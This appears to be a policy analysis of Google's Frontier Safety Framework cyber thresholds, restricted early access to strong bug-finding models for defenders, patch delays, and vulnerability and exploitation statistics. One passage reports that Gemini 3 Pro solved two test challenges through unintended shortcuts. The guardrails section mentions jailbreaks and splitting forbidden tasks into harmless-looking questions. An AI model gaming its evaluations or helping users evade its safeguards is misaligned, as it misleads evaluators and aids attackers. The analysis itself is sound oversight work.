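### How the Frontier Safety Framework treats cyber risk

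The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could add to severe harm unless Google takes precautions. The cyber threshold applies to a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

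The process has four main steps:

1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, Google tests it for the relevant abilities.
2. If the results pass an alert threshold, set so that it gives warning before a model reaches the critical level, specialists examine how close the model is.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, Google adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
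4. An internal governance body decides whether the release can go ahead.

Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, for example to "a small number of trusted testers". It would be hard to call more than 650 organisations a small number. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does include a cyber assessment.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company measured cyber risk for an earlier model. To learn how much cheaper a model could make a major cyberattack, Google's researchers studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. With outside or in-house specialists, they divided each attack into seven phases, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's final aim, and estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate.

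The tests covered four skills: researching a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on single tasks, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a cautious way to test for danger, since a determined attacker can also try repeatedly, though it would be a generous way to present a defensive tool's performance.

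These results passed the alert threshold. But Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulated an attack from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Outside testers found that it was quick at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. In February 2026, Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the critical level either, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Google kept its safeguards in place for both models. Neither conclusion is much evidence about Argon or Carbon, which are considerably stronger.

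Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its published model summaries, still had no entry for Carbon in late November, about two weeks after the public release. The framework requires an assessment before release but not a public card by then, so the missing entry does not show that Google skipped the assessment.

### Where the benefit to defenders enters

The cyber threshold measures help to attackers. The method in the Gemini 3 Pro report estimates only how much a model lowers attackers' costs, although one could read "additional expected harm" as a net figure that subtracts the attacks defenders prevent. Under this method, a model that prevented three serious attacks for every one it assisted could still reach the critical level.

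The factors that Google lists for judging a release also leave out the benefit to defenders. The listed factors are the strength of the safeguards, the likelihood and consequences of misuse, the scope of the release, what other public models can do, and the record of past incidents. The governance body could still consider defensive benefit, since the list is not exhaustive and a general note mentions "balancing safety with innovation", but the rules don't require it to.

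An early release to defenders also fits the framework as a way to reduce risk. Google writes that "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk" than large public ones, and it lists user verification among possible safeguards. The Argon report likewise places Fairwind under mitigations, separately from the cyber assessment. In public, Google presents Fairwind mainly as help for defenders.

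There are reasons to leave the benefit out of the risk calculation. The harm from a misused model could be immediate, whereas the benefit comes only once repairs reach users, and a company eager to release a product could easily overestimate that benefit. But the process then gives no weight to the harm that delay does to defenders outside the programme.

The framework's cyber rules do mention defence once, as a reason for less strict security. They recommend how well a company should protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Google's safeguards. For a model at the critical cyber level, Google recommends security level 2+, which is lower than its recommendation for models that greatly speed up AI research. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but argues that because of "the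 potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation", the benefits of stricter protection probably don't justify the harm to innovation.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the head-start argument. If a state stole Carbon's weights on the first day of restricted access, it would have the model without guardrails while defenders were only beginning to use it. If defenders can adapt fast enough to make that tolerable, exclusive access matters less than Google suggests. If they need the time, the weights deserve more protection while access is restricted. Google could answer that one state using a stolen model in secret would do less damage than criminals everywhere using a public one, but that argument is not in the framework.

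### Thirteen days and a patch that takes 20 to 70

Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* reports how long Google Cloud's Clemens Viernickel told analysts it takes to find and fix a vulnerability. Speaking at the launch of CodeMender's customer version, he said that discovery now takes minutes to days, but that developing, testing and approving a patch can take 20 to 70 days. Carbon's head start lasted 13 days, which is shorter than that patching time.

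| Defender finds a flaw with Carbon | Patch approved after 20 days | Patch approved after 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October, launch day | 17 November, 7 days after wider access | 6 January, 57 days after |
| 7 November | 27 November, 17 days after | 16 January, 67 days after |

A defender who found a flaw on the first day and repaired it at the fast end of Viernickel's range would still have finished a week too late. Finishing within 13 days would require cutting the repair time by between 35% and 81%, and users would then have to install the update. Defenders who got access after the launch had fewer than 13 days.

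The figures are rough, since the article gives no source for the range and Viernickel was promoting a product meant to shorten this process. Some teams are much faster. SQLite's developers fixed the October 2024 bug on the day they received the report. Flynn's claim of patches within minutes could be true of writing the code, but people would still have to test and approve the patches. Thirteen days may be enough for a well-staffed project to fix an urgent flaw, but it is probably too short for a company that sells hospital software and has to test each update with its customers.

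Defenders had also used other strong models before Carbon. By 10 November, the first Fairwind members had been able to use 3.8 Flash Cyber for 69 days and Argon for 41. Those longer periods apply to the easier flaws that the earlier models could find, so the 13-day limit matters most for flaws that only Carbon could find. Even the longer periods fall within Viernickel's range or just short of its upper end, so a slow repair might still not have been ready.

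As with Flash Cyber, holding Carbon back helps only if public models can't find the same flaws, and Google does not control when its rivals release models that can. The framework uses similar reasoning about release, stating that when comparable public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Riley reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released about a week before Argon, scored 74.2% on a long software-engineering test, compared with Argon's 77.9%. The test does not measure the ability to find flaws, but the small gap suggests that a lead in capability may not last long.

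Google also did not publicly tie the timing of wider access to the progress of repairs. Its stated conditions for Argon and Carbon concerned feedback and better safeguards. Once the safeguards were ready, it could widen access even if defenders were still waiting for patches. A programme designed around repairs might have asked members to report, in confidence, how many serious flaws remained unfixed, and delayed the release while the number was high. Google may collect such figures privately, but it did not include them in its announced conditions.

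### Guardrails on the public version

One reply to the arithmetic is that Google gave the public a different version from the one it gave defenders. The public version has guardrails, so the defenders' advantage continues after 10 November for as long as those guardrails hold. On this view, the 13 days were mostly for refining the guardrails, and it matters less that patches take longer than that.

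The strength of this reply depends on how easily attackers can get round the guardrails. Zorz reports that teams inside and outside Google tested Argon's safeguards by attacking them, and Pogorelec describes Carbon as having real-time defences against misuse. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a page about an earlier model, says the company was still working to improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Attackers can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. The most useful test would compare what skilled attackers achieve using the public version of Carbon with what Fairwind members achieve without guardrails. Carbon's published cyber scores cannot provide this comparison.

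Guardrails also affect defenders outside the programme, who may meet the same refusals as criminals. A criminal can try a jailbreak or turn to an open model with weaker restrictions, while a volunteer maintainer may give up. Wider Fairwind membership would reduce this problem but also give more people access to the unrestricted model.

### Early access for the most important software

The other reply is that, before the public release, defenders only have to repair the software whose failure would do the most harm. Flynn argued that securing a core technology platform could protect "millions of downstream users at once". Chrome's developers can fix a flaw and send the update directly to users, sometimes within about two weeks. If the makers of the main browsers, operating systems and cloud services use their early access well, a short head start could prevent a good deal of damage.

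This works best when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Hospitals, telephone companies and power suppliers mostly run software that other companies wrote. With Argon they might find a serious flaw, but they would have to report it and wait for the supplier, which may not be a Fairwind member. In the meantime they could sometimes switch off the affected feature or block internet access to it. For example, when Wiz found a flaw in hospital software, the scan was free and apparently quick, but the repair depended on the software's maker.

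## What public vulnerability records show about attackers and defenders so far

Google's head-start policy is based on the assumption that AI bug-finding makes users safer if defenders do it first. A direct test would compare how many attacks succeed now with how many would have succeeded without such tools, but nobody can observe the second number. Public records contain partial substitutes, such as how many flaws are disclosed, how severe and how old they are, and how soon vendors fix them or attackers exploit them.

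*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026) compares a decade of these records with common predictions about AI. The researchers, from the US standards agency NIST and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, used the CVE List of 31 October 2026, which held 304,028 records published since 2018. They took repair times from the Zero Day Initiative and Chrome's bug tracker. For attacks, they used public collections of exploit code and the dates on which CISA added flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

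| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Share scored critical or high | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
| Severe bugs at least ten years old, reported per month | 2025 rate | 6 to 11 times that rate from July to October |
| Median time from report to fix (Zero Day Initiative) | 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 | Within the same range |
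| Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 | Within the same range |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 | 5 days |

### What the rise in records means

The number of CVE records can rise because code has more bugs, but also because more people are searching, tools have improved or organisations are more willing to file. Records increased for every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers, so a change in one organisation's habits cannot explain the whole rise. Still, GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft together accounted for two thirds of it.

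In all of 2025, 268 records named an AI system as the finder, compared with 2,290 from January to October 2026. The 2026 records make up less than 3% of the total, but most records name no tool, so the true share is probably higher. The issuers of the records are a better clue to AI's role. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records about their own code as a year earlier, while third parties issued 1.6 times as many. Between 2019 and 2025, the number from vendors and projects had never grown by more than 1.3 times in a year. Because vendors already had access to their own code, Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

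The severity scores do not measure how likely an attack is, and they began rising before AI agents were finding many bugs. For organisations that issued records in 2025, the share of records scored critical or high rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, then reached 57% in the latest months. Flaws credited to AI were about as severe as other flaws from the same issuers.

The increase in old bugs is more encouraging for defenders. Attackers could have used a severe ten-year-old bug throughout that time, and audits and fuzzers missed it. But most of the increase followed the general rise in records. The researchers knew the age of most Linux kernel bugs but of only 2 to 3% of the others. The records also don't show whether attackers already knew about any of them.

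More people are also finding bugs. The records list 10,326 distinct finders in 2026, up from 3,987 over the same months of 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. Finding bugs seems to have become easier for newcomers, presumably including criminals, who keep their discoveries out of the CVE List.

### Reports that nobody fixes

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 advisories, the median stayed just under that limit, so vendors typically kept meeting the deadline while disclosures doubled. But none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, and the median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so an increase in ignored reports would not affect it. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, though it was based on only 28 fixed cases. Chrome developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws from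 outside reports that named an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026.

The share of reports that ever led to a fix varied much more:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester of the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
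| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The first row gives the total number of Big Sleep's reports to outside projects, which Google's announcements left out. People outside Google counted the reports using the company's own tracker. The count is good evidence that outside projects accepted most of the reports as worth fixing, but it is small and doesn't measure how much unpaid work the fixes took.

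Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the way a report arrives may not explain the gap. syzbot's 26% predates AI discovery, which suggests that any large stream of reports can arrive faster than people can fix the flaws. *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar backlog. Of 1,611 AI-discovered flaws that the security company VulnCheck was tracking against a 90-day deadline, only 27 had a patch by 21 July 2026, though some of those deadlines may not yet have passed.

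### Three ways to time an attack

Whether attacks are getting faster depends on the measure used. VulnCheck found that they clearly sped up in the first half of 2026, according to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Google's Mandiant business had reported an even larger speedup over several years, which Lbath and colleagues cite alongside their own result.

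| Data | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | CVE record | Listing, if within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days since 2022, no trend |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |

These results can all be correct. VulnCheck's median includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting long after publication, while the CISA measure excludes them with its 90-day limit. Mandiant's average can fall below zero because some attacks start before a patch exists. Most of the decline in that average came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. VulnCheck also found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

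CISA's catalogue is also far from complete. Jericho (2026), in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, counted 1,559 entries in it in April, compared with 4,757 in VulnCheck's catalogue and 7,014 in VulnDB. A listing date can also be later than the first attack. The researchers needed time to see which flaws attackers would use, so their 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July and cannot show whether attacks sped up in the autumn.

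### Google's September analysis

The Google Threat Intelligence Group studied disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026 and concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 for January, so the two teams probably define or date disclosures differently, but both found steep growth.

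Google saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that zero-days averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the monthly totals leaves about 2.6 already public flaws a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. Google attributed most of the growth to public flaws. That is consistent with the calculation, but zero-days still made up about three of the seven extra cases a month, with 22 in August alone.

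Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that only about one in 431 of the year's disclosed flaws was seen under attack, but the number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months. The second figure matters more to potential victims, because a small share of a much larger total can still mean more attacks. Neither figure measures the number of victims or the damage.

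Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. On Google's own risk scale, 58% of the AI-found flaws were medium and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3% of each group was above medium, so the AI-found flaws were less often low-risk but no more likely to be among the most dangerous. Google thinks this largely reflects where researchers point their agents. Lbath and colleagues found that AI-credited flaws were no more severe than others from the same issuers, which supports that explanation.

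In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. Google called such cases an early indicator, not an established trend. That caution fits VulnCheck's broader count, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in its data. Garrity concluded that, for now, AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do.

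### What a patch gives away

As of September, Google had seen no fully autonomous AI attack systems used against real targets. Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported one that turned published patches into working attacks. Riley reports Google's explanation for the use of patches, which is that they are a limited body of material, so analyzing them may be a more efficient use of AI than searching for unknown flaws. Google also found that the new attack tools leave conspicuous traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

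Attackers can use a published fix to target people who have not installed it, and the harm depends on how fast people update and how fast attackers work. Lbath and colleagues cite older measurements in which half of the vulnerable machines had a patch after 27 days with silent updates and after 41 days with manual ones. If people kept updating at a steady rate, 20% of the silently updated machines and 34% of the manually updated ones would still be exposed 63 days after the patch, Mandiant's average time to attack for 2018–19. If the attack began after 5 days, 88% and 92% would be exposed. Even automatic updates help little against an attack that fast unless they arrive within days.

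Even when Big Sleep or CodeMender finds a real flaw and the patch is correct, some users can be worse off for a while. Whether they are worse off overall depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. If attackers would not have found it, the patch creates a new danger for users who are slow to update. If some attackers already knew about it, the patch stops them from using it against updated systems but exposes slow updaters to more attackers.

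Google's short post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's AI Threat Defense package as the answer to the November findings. CodeMender, part of that package, can speed up patch writing but cannot make other people install the patches.

### Whether defenders can use up the bugs

Optimists expect the supply of serious bugs to run low. Lbath and colleagues list Google's Heather Adkins among those who expect the surge to pass once defenders have gone through existing code. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) predicted that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after "a critical window of risk". The rise in decade-old bugs fits this view, since each old bug that is fixed everywhere leaves one fewer to find.

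The argument holds only if bugs are sparse rather than plentiful, in Bruce Schneier's terms. Fixing 300 serious bugs removes 30% of an attacker's options in a program that has 1,000, but only 0.3% in one that has 100,000. Older research is divided. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that discoveries in the OpenBSD operating system declined after years of audits. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date, but this doesn't rule out later depletion, because a sweep that will eventually succeed also begins with a surge of discoveries.

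In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor argues that nobody knows how many bugs remain and that new techniques keep uncovering large batches, as fuzzing did before AI. On this view, defenders can exhaust only the bugs that current tools can find, and a stronger model then finds more for them to fix.

New code also adds bugs to the stock. Suppose programmers add 1,000 serious bugs a year and defenders remove 20% of the existing stock each year. The stock settles at 5,000, where additions and removals balance. If AI raises the removal rate to 50%, the stock falls to 2,000 but never reaches zero. Checking code before release, as Big Sleep does for V8, instead reduces the number of bugs added each year.

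Defenders must also fix flaws before attackers exploit them. By an older estimate, other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of secretly held zero-days each year, so a defender's fix seldom closed a flaw that an attacker already had. AI may be changing that, because similar tools can find the same bugs. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used on many websites, within six weeks, and attack attempts began before the agreed publication date. When attackers and defenders find more of the same bugs, each fix is more valuable, but defenders have less time to deliver it. Lbath and colleagues also found that downloadable models trail closed ones by about eight months on security benchmarks, so defenders with restricted models have a lead of months rather than years.

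Pessimists put more weight on slow patching. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says the danger lies "in the deployment gap", not in the code itself. The best support for this view is the growth in attacks on already public flaws and Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. However, the time to a CISA listing had not changed up to mid-July, which counts against it. Lbath and colleagues say the records don't show whether defenders are keeping up with the extra flaws, or whether attackers are not yet using AI at scale or are using it in ways the catalogues miss.

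The two views may each be right about different software. Finding and fixing many old bugs should help Chrome's users fairly soon, because its makers control the updates. But the owner of a hospital scanner may wait months for the same library fix, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime.

### Why the records cannot isolate Google's agents

Even if all 87 of Big Sleep's outside reports had produced CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, they would make up about 0.1% of the records from that period. That many reports could matter a great deal to a particular library, but they would not show up in a national or worldwide trend. Big Sleep's work on V8 adds more, but it is hard to trace because by 2026 Chrome's notes often credited only "Google". CodeMender's work is even harder to trace because Google has not listed its first 72 fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite that figure as evidence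 that by October 2025 agents could patch real software unaided, but they took it from Google's announcement, so it is not a separate confirmation.

Some of the agents' most useful work would leave no public record. A flaw that Big Sleep catches before release needs no CVE number, and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting one. Other AI systems were also finding flaws over the same period. Anthropic alone reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs by mid-2026.

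A controlled trial could separate the effects. Google could run Big Sleep on a random half of a set of similar open-source projects, give both halves the same help with repairs, and count the serious flaws that other people later found in each half. For CodeMender, it could attach patches to a random half of new OSS-Fuzz reports and measure how soon fixes reached users and how often maintainers had to correct them. If a flaw proved dangerous, Google would have to give maintainers the withheld patch quickly, which would weaken the comparison but not ruin it.
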